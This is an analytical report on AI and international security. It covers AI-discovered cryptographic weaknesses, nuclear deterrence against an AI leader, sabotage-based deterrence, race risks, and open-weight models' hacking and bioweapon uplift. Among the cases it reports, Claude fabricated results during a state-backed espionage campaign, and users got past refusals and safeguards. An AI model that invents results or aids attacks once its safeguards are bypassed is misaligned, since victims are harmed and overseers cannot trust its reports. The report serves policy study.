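In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two smaller discoveries. Researchers using Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

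The next findings were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and have not published their methods.

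Nobody has announced a working break of RSA. The NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the labs believe they could plausibly crack it with enough computing power.

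Spies can profit from a future break even now. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the danger in a simple rule. If data must stay secret for x years, changing to safer encryption takes y years and the old encryption falls in z years, some secrets will leak when

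x + y > z.

If a government needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and takes three years to switch to new encryption, a rival that breaks the old encryption at any time in the next 13 years will expose messages that should still be secret. The new encryption doesn't protect old messages that the rival has already copied.

A broken signature scheme would be more useful for sabotage. An attacker could forge the signature a computer uses to check that an update comes from its manufacturer, then install malware on a great many machines. An attack on that scale would probably reveal the break, whereas reading stored messages might not.

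Much therefore depends on timing. China's lag of six to eight months suggests that a developer there could make similar discoveries around the middle of 2027, unless those discoveries require more computing power than it has. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of that year. Many others will take longer, since NIST's 2024 draft timetable allowed the older methods until 2035. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA is now telling operators of classified and military networks to speed up immediately.

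The NSA also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times account summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei says one fear was that China would steal the results. The NSA has since disputed reports of the request, according to Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

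A pause would leave less to steal and give more time to change systems before anyone could exploit the weaknesses. But it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from finding them by itself. The companies' statement cites this argument, which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument because it suggests that capable models lead different researchers to similar results.

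If a hostile intelligence service had made the discoveries first, it would have had strong reason to keep them secret and go on reading encrypted messages. Chinese planners can have the same worry about the US government, which now knows of weaknesses in encryption that Chinese organisations may also use and hasn't published the details.

Codebreaking alone has rarely been decisive. Britain began reading some of Germany's Enigma messages in 1940, but the Allies took five more years to win the war. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read most of the submarines' messages for about ten months. A modern codebreaking lead could give a country command of cyberspace for months or years, until its rivals changed their encryption. That lead would not be decisive unless it also let the country find or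 disable a rival's nuclear forces.

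## Judging whether other states could resist or stop the leader

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to one state dominating all the others. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that they are much of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union avoided total war, since each could expect the other to destroy it in reply to an attack. Each had a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first attack to retaliate. For a lead in AI to be decisive, the leader would have to take that capability away from every nuclear-armed rival.

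James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks this is very unlikely. In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

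This reasoning contradicts the modeling assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the loser of the AGI race cannot retaliate, since a country that lost would still have its missiles.

But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without them, or land of minor importance from a country that has them. A hostile state with a large lead in AI might therefore coerce much of the world but still be unable to make the United States, China or Russia give up anything vital. Japan and Germany rely on an American promise to use nuclear weapons on their behalf, which is harder to believe than a promise of self-defence.

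### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could make the ocean "transparent" and locate every mobile missile launcher. Pruet and colleagues describe how better magnetic sensing might make the ocean transparent. Researchers already use AI to pick faint magnetic signals out of background noise. AI might also discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough.

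A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. To cover an area A with sensors of range r, an attacker needs roughly

A / (πr²)

of them. For 10 million square kilometres of ocean, that is about 3.2 million sensors with a range of one kilometre, or 32,000 with a range of ten. Better sensors could turn an impossible project into a merely enormous one. Natural changes in the magnetic field would still hide weak signals, and the rival would probably notice the ships laying the sensors.

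The attacker would then have to destroy everything it had found, almost simultaneously. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each target. The outcomes would actually be linked, since one error in the tracking software could save dozens of launchers and one breakthrough could expose a whole fleet. Fearon argues that the attacker could never estimate its chances reliably, because thousands of steps have to go right and nobody can rehearse the whole operation.

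The defender can also make the search harder. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and move launchers at random, so that no intelligence can predict their movements without seeing the order. Countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. Fearon cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be intractable even for quantum computers.

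This argument is weaker over the long term because submarines take years to build and stay in service for decades. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, a rival might find ways to defeat the submarines faster than the navy can modify them. But the attacker would also need time to build its equipment. Deploying decoys and changing patrol routes takes much less time than building tens of thousands of undersea sensors, so the defender should usually be able to respond if it notices what the attacker is doing.

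### Stopping missiles and cutting off commanders

A leader might also try to shoot down the missiles that survive. Suppose a rival has W warheads, a first strike destroys a share k of them, and missile defences stop a share d of the rest. On average, the number that get through is

W × (1 − k) × (1 − d).

The table uses 600 warheads, roughly what analysts credited China with in 2025, and assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

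| Share destroyed by the first strike | Share of the rest stopped by defences | Average number that get through | Chance that none do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Missile defence that would be hopeless against a full attack could be quite effective against the few missiles left after a first strike, so Chinese officials may have good reason to fear Golden Dome even if it could never stop their whole arsenal. Small arsenals are also much more vulnerable. North Korea may have about 50 warheads. If a first strike had a 90% chance of destroying each one, and missile defence had a 90% chance of intercepting each survivor, there would be a 61% chance that none got through.

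Better defences would also push rivals towards other ways of delivering a bomb. They could build missiles that change course unpredictably, release undersea drones near ports or smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get through despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. AI might help catch smugglers too, but he doubts any government could be sure it had caught them all. Hidden bombs would also bring new dangers, including theft and accidents.

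Disabling the rival's command systems could leave its weapons intact but unusable, at least for a while. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would produce a weapon able to override cyber defences and shut down enemy command systems. Such a cyberattack is more worrying than new sensors or interceptors because the attacker has much less to build, so the victim might get no warning.

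Governments can reduce the danger by keeping nuclear command systems strictly separate from other networks. Submarines still need radio messages, which Fearon suggests protecting with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random, match the messages in length, stay secret and are never reused, no advance in mathematics can break them, including the recent discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments can also prepare for losing contact with their submarines. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if the government no longer exists.

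Fearon offers no defence against an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force, though he thinks a country facing such an AI would have worse problems. Some defences against a disarming attack also make an accidental war more likely. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders died. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

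They also object that Fearon plays down the threat on the grounds that superintelligence is hard to imagine, when something hard to imagine can still be likely. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show how an attacker would overcome the need for hardware, secrecy and near-perfect success. An AI-enabled disarming strike on the United States, Russia or China looks infeasible today. Even after a breakthrough in sensors or missile defence, the attacker would probably need years to build enough of the new systems.

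### Sabotage as deterrence

Rivals might sabotage such a project before anyone completed it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using this threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, in the extreme, striking data centres. States would expect this response and so would not try.

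Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to act whether the project succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, its owner could threaten their survival, and if its owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. They believe MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation. To keep it stable, they recommend making escalation steps clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

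This only works if rivals can detect a bid for dominance. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection that governments can make informed estimates of each other's computing power because chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide. But he doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. Pruet and colleagues add that rivals may be unable to detect even major discoveries made in a small data centre. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would need spies or hackers inside the company to learn as much.

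It's also unclear what should trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear explosion, AI progress has no obvious point at which a commercial project becomes a bid for dominance, because nearly every leading developer wants to build better models and use them to speed up research. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, notes that a precise red line can backfire because it tells an opponent how far it can safely go. A vague one leaves both sides unsure what would trigger an attack.

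Sabotage would have to do lasting damage to stop the leader. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 but delayed the nuclear programme by perhaps a year or two. AI projects may recover faster, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. The chips are also fairly easy to replace, at least for the United States. On Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia takes about 17 days to make chips with as much computing power as all of Colossus 2. Huawei would need about a month to replace the chips at its much smaller Horinger site. Rebuilding the halls and power supply would take longer, but to stop a determined superpower, a rival would have to attack many sites repeatedly.

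Repeated attacks are much harder to keep secret. Mueller argues that limited, deniable attacks are difficult to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, but such attacks also tend to do less damage. If AI helps developers defend their networks, cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. That would be the most dangerous outcome, because a state that was sure it had to act could not do so covertly.

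Judging by past cases, governments are reluctant to make such attacks on nuclear powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but held back even though China had not yet tested a bomb. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with the other over research that looks harmless.

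China may also prefer to let American developers continue. Mueller suggests that Beijing could follow closely behind, spy on American laboratories and try to make better use of their discoveries. If China were learning from the leader's models, destroying them would cut off that source of knowledge.

MAIM therefore seems a weak guarantee against a gradual or secret bid for dominance. It is more plausible against a large, visible project that the government behind it openly describes as an attempt to dominate the world. MAIM also conflicts with Frelinger and Mueller's advice that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Resilience makes an attack less tempting, but MAIM works only if each side can still seriously damage the other's projects.

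### When a trailing state has reason to strike first

Whether a state would attack depends partly on how suddenly it expects to lose. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If AI improves gradually as developers add more resources, the trailing country has little reason to attack, because it can live with the consequences of waiting. If an abrupt improvement would quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing country may fear losing more by waiting than by fighting.

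A simple calculation makes the difference clearer. Let q be the chance that the leader gains a harmful advantage and uses it, L the trailing country's loss if that happens, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war. Waiting costs qL on average. Attacking costs C + (1 − s)qL. The trailing country therefore has a reason to attack if

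s × q × L > C.

The examples below count the loss of national independence as 100 and set C at 10. All the numbers are made up.

| Situation | q | L | s | Expected benefit of attacking | Attack? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Gradual gains | 50% | 10 | 50% | 2.5 | No |
| Abrupt gains | 50% | 100 | 50% | 25 | Yes |
| Abrupt gains, but the trailing country's nuclear forces are secure | 10% | 100 | 50% | 5 | No |
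| Abrupt gains, but sabotage will probably fail | 50% | 100 | 15% | 7.5 | No |

A trailing country with secure nuclear weapons has less need to attack the leader, because the leader is less able to threaten its survival. An attack is also more dangerous if the leader has nuclear weapons. A preventive war between the United States and China therefore looks unlikely unless one of them believes an AI breakthrough is about to make its own nuclear forces useless.

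That belief could start a war even if it is wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the real pace of AI. Rendall and colleagues think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which lowers the risk. But November's *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion suggests that Chinese officials have begun to take it more seriously. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Such a crisis is most likely over Taiwan, because the United States and China both care intensely about its future and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

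Progress at the end of 2026 looks closer to the gradual case. Even if the gap grew by six months a year, the follower would be worried but would have no reason to risk nuclear war. Individual skills can still jump ahead, as recent progress in hacking and codebreaking shows. Pruet and colleagues call this "spiky AI". A country that feared American codebreaking would do much better to replace its encryption than to bomb a data centre.

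### The dangers of racing

Trying to win the AI race as fast as possible could create the dangers that a lead is supposed to prevent. Rendall and colleagues describe three such dangers for the United States.

- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race. If China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, an American race could persuade it to begin.
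- **War.** Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, so both sides might think they would win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its systems.
- **Loss of control.** Developers in a hurry have less time for safety research and more reason to loosen restraints. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

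Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues consider this potentially the worst danger, since the winner would suffer too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare several powers taking this risk to a global game of Russian roulette.

The usual argument against restraint is that it could give the lead to a worse actor. If the United States stopped and China continued, Chinese developers might reach superintelligence first, with fewer checks on how their government used it. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to work on safety and can negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

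Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China not attacking first, and on the United States then being able either to make China accept its rules or to overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also depends on an American government choosing to use its lead to make AI safer, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

In another essay in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, questions the assumption that slower AI development is safer. She thinks the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI, because governments may misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race could shorten this period. Brundage disagrees, because competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness as well as speed, and a race for military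 advantage is more likely to produce secrecy.

The longer a leader holds back, the more of its lead it loses. A leader eight months ahead could spend three months on safety and still be about five months ahead, if its rival kept to the same pace. If the leader paused indefinitely and the rival didn't, the leader would eventually lose its lead. So the leader has options between racing and surrendering, although a short pause might not be enough to solve a hard safety problem.

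The trade-off also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose racing reduces the chance of a hostile state winning from 30% to 10% but increases the chance of losing control from 5% to 15%. Racing is worthwhile only if a hostile victory would be more than half as bad as losing control. If racing also adds a risk of war, a hostile victory would have to be even worse to justify it. People will tend to favour racing if they expect superintelligence to obey its owner, but not if they expect it to be hard to control, even if they deeply distrust the Chinese government.

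Under either view, the leader could take some measures without giving up much. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety research with China, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains from a rival losing control of its AI. Sharing is harder with AI than with nuclear locks, because methods that make a model follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to an army.

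### Reassuring rivals

A leader could also lower the risk of attack by convincing others that it won't use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest explore how the United States might do this. A promise alone isn't enough, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promise.

In their model, a leader gains V by breaking its promise and pays a penalty m, such as damage to its reputation. The promise is credible only if

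m ≥ V.

Powerful AI makes this condition hard to meet, because it could make V enormous, and a country that no longer needed trade partners or allies might suffer little from losing its reputation. A rival might also trust the current president but worry about the next one, or about how absolute power would change either of them.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much either. A peaceful government and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one has more to gain from the delay. A useful measure therefore has to make the promise harder to break or give the government more to lose by breaking it. The paper discusses several such measures, some highly speculative.

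| Measure | How it could reassure rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models' rules | The models would refuse to help destroy another state's independence | Users often get around refusals, and rivals can't easily check for secret models |
| Giving Congress more power over first strikes | A president would need to consult or persuade others before attacking | A brief attack without soldiers might fall outside the law, and presidents can delay reporting covert action |
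| Placing chips in a third country as collateral | The United States could use the chips remotely but would lose them if it attacked | A dominant country might not need the chips, or might take them back by force |
| Building weapons that work only after an enemy attack | The weapons could not carry out a first strike | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the United States might keep ordinary weapons too |
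| Installing automatic switches that disable key American systems after a first strike | The attacker would immediately lose much of its own power | A false alarm could disable the systems, and new systems might lack the switch |

The United States is least likely to accept the measures that would bind it most firmly. Patell and Guest concede that the last three are well outside ordinary policy and that it is far from obvious the United States should adopt them. Some could even increase suspicion. For example, announcing new rules for AI-designed weapons might make other states think such weapons were nearly ready.

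Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, though. Rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would use it against them. In the abrupt case above, the trailing country no longer has a reason to attack if it thinks the chance that the leader will gain and use such an advantage is below 20%. Several weak measures together might lower its estimate that far, especially if it expects to catch up within a few years.

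China would find it harder to reassure other states if it took the lead. It has no independent legislature or courts that could stop its leaders from breaking a promise, so it would have to rely more on inspections, collateral and technical limits on its weapons. If it refused all three, its rivals would have good reason to expect it to use its lead against them.

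## Assessing weaker states, terrorists and criminals

North Korea, a ransomware gang or a terrorist cell can't build a frontier model, so the number of chips they have is a poor measure of the danger they pose. That danger depends on which capabilities they can download, rent or misuse, how long after frontier developers they get them, and how much uplift those capabilities give. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than without it.

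None of these actors could plausibly gain a decisive advantage from a free model, because everyone else can download it too and the strongest states have better ones. They can still do great damage. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel some 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. WannaCry spread through a software flaw that the NSA had found, using an NSA tool that someone had stolen and published online four weeks earlier. The attack gave North Korea no lasting power over any of the countries it hit.

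The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a simple formula for dangers like this:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Risk is calculated here by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who wants to do harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence is the resulting damage. If AI doubles the threat but better security halves the vulnerability, the risk stays the same as long as the consequence doesn't change. The federation warns that AI may raise all three at once. If each rose by half, the risk would more than triple.

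Attackers who can't get round a closed model's safeguards can wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability. They still need hardware, but they can rent it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, a copy would fill the memory of 38 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $95 an hour, which many criminal gangs could afford.

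### How well free models can hack

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The two ends of the July range come from different tests. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security training and others to an expert with ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, on these tasks. The second test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was then almost seven months old. The institute has fewer simulated networks than tasks, so it treats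 the longer lag as weaker evidence.

Free models were also much cheaper to run. A long attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could try it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the leading American models. The institute and CAISI used this benchmark in their joint test later in July. It contains 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and grades how far a model gets towards a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's result doesn't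 rule out a low success rate, because a model with a true rate of 7% would still fail on all 41 flaws about one time in 20.

K3 did better against a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. CAISI reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then released the weights.

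By December a free model had reached a higher level. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model with one that was among the most capable closed models in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results on three new ranges.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
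|---|---|---|
| Small company with standard protections, attacked from inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Similar company with tighter security, attacked from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi's three successes to Mythos 5's two don't show that Kimi is better, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed three or more times in ten attempts about a third of the time. Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which fits the July estimate of the lag. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

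Moonshot had tried to limit the danger by removing hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but it still beat its predecessor. Filtering therefore slowed the increase in hacking ability but didn't stop it. The Chinese government is also worried about such tools, and in October it proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware.

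The third range in the table, Zero Energy, separates the free models from the current frontier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), though a set-up error gave it a head start.

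### What the hacking tests leave out

Nobody defends the network in any of these ranges, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Every range except Zero Energy also has a route planted for the attacker to find. Real companies often have similar weaknesses, but a model that succeeds in three of ten tests would probably do worse against a company that was actively defending its network.

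Some limits of the tests could make open models look weaker than they are. The institute did little to improve the performance of the open models it tested in July, and a skilled group might get more from them with better tools or further training. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the practical gap between open and closed models may be smaller than the gap in scores.

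A low success rate is also less of a problem for criminals than for a state at war, so cheap, unreliable hacking adds more to crime than to military power. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, attacking 1,000 companies as weak as the second one in the table would cost about $42,000 and, at one success in ten, break into about 100 of them. A ransomware gang doesn't care which 100, but a government at war may need to disable one particular military network, which will probably be much better defended.

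### Attacks that models have already carried out

The best-known case involved a commercial model. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded.

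Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, a figure repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. If human labour was the main limit, the same team could now run five to ten times as many operations. But it is hard to define what counts as a share of the work, and Claude sometimes reported results it had made up. The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* notes that the hackers had to check critical steps themselves. Some security researchers doubted the account, partly because Anthropic published few technical details that others could check.

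China's hackers used a product that much weaker groups can also buy. Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts because the model ran on servers it could monitor. If the hackers had run a free model on their own hardware, only the victims would have had a chance to notice.

According to CyberInsider, Google had not seen attackers run a whole operation autonomously as of September 2026. In November, Google reported such an operation. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that found flaws in widely used software and attacked them with no human involved at any stage. Google's analysts identified the language as Russian from comments in the code, but did not name a group or state. The data they recovered pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that the attackers were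 not trying to win a war.

Other attackers have gained mainly in speed. ITPro reports that one criminal, using an AI coding chatbot, took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details. A campaign of that size would usually need more people. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may explain some of that rise, but the count doesn't show how much.

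*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the attacks' low cost to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But it says that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, that the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise lack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools also generate a lot of detectable activity, which helps defenders spot them, at least until someone builds stealthier ones.

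Weaker states can use the same tools. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers use Artex, the attack software that the NCSC sees most often. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Mark0's summary of Google's research, reports that North Korean groups have shown growing interest in using AI to find software flaws. The most obvious use for North Korea is to steal more cryptocurrency, which could pay for more missiles.

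So far the damage has been much smaller than some people feared. Epoch AI reports sceptics' argument that the release of GPT-5.5, which matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, did not cause a catastrophe. That argument is weaker for models with public weights, because GPT-5.5's developer could still block misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public only since November, and attackers may need time to build tools around them.

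### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of money

A biological weapon is the most likely way for a small group to kill very large numbers of people. In the worst case it could start a pandemic, which would kill people across borders and might reach the attackers too. Even a pandemic would not give the group control over the survivors, though a group that only wants to kill may not care about that.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the most useful test of what such a group can do without AI. By the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets of as much as $1 billion by some estimates, and its own laboratories. Its leader wanted mass death, and the head of its biological programme had studied virology as a graduate student. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

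The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money, time and intent, but it lacked practical skill and the ability to see its own mistakes. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. Its leader promoted people for loyalty and expected quick results, and secrecy kept the cult's scientists from asking outsiders for help. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed jailed members for a 2011 CNAS study, stressed that the work depended heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and can't easily write down.

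Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people and injured thousands. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Skill and access seem to have mattered far more than wealth.

A capable model might have helped Aum's scientists find their mistakes, and they could have consulted it at any hour without risking a leak. It could not have given them practical laboratory skill, made their leader patient or kept the police away. How much difference AI would make therefore depends on how far a group is held back by missing information rather than by other obstacles.

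### Trials of biological uplift

Researchers can measure part of this by giving some people AI and internet access, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well the two groups do. OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation Active Site have run such trials, as have the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, working together.

| Trial | Design | Result with AI, compared with internet alone |
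|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions, half of them with GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups wrote plans, some with Claude Opus 4 | Average score of 63%, against 25% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices worked on biology problems at a computer | About 4.2 times as accurate |
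| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with mid-2025 models | 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, against 6.6% |

AI's help on written tests has grown quickly. GPT-4 made no clear difference, but a year later Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by about two and a half. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with such weapons. In the Scale AI trial, novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. About 90% of the novices said they had little trouble getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

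The laboratory trial is the closest to Aum's problem, and AI's advantage disappeared in that trial. Participants did harmless tasks that stood in for part of the work of making a virus. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the main set of tasks. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI didn't help at all. With so few successes, a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated afterwards that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains can also build up. If someone had to succeed at five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of each by 1.4, the chance of finishing would rise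 more than fivefold. With a multiplier of 0.74, which is also consistent with the trial's results, it would fall by almost four-fifths.

The participants also differ from real attackers. They had only eight weeks, while Aum had years, but they had a working laboratory and legal supplies and didn't have to hide from the police. None had the training of a hostile government's scientists, who might gain more from help with a difficult research problem than from basic instruction.

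All the models in these trials are now old. The free models of late 2026 are well ahead of the closed models of mid-2025, so anyone can now download a better model than the laboratory group used. The trials don't justify confidence that AI still gives little practical help. The most useful new evidence would be a larger laboratory trial with current models and people who already have some training.

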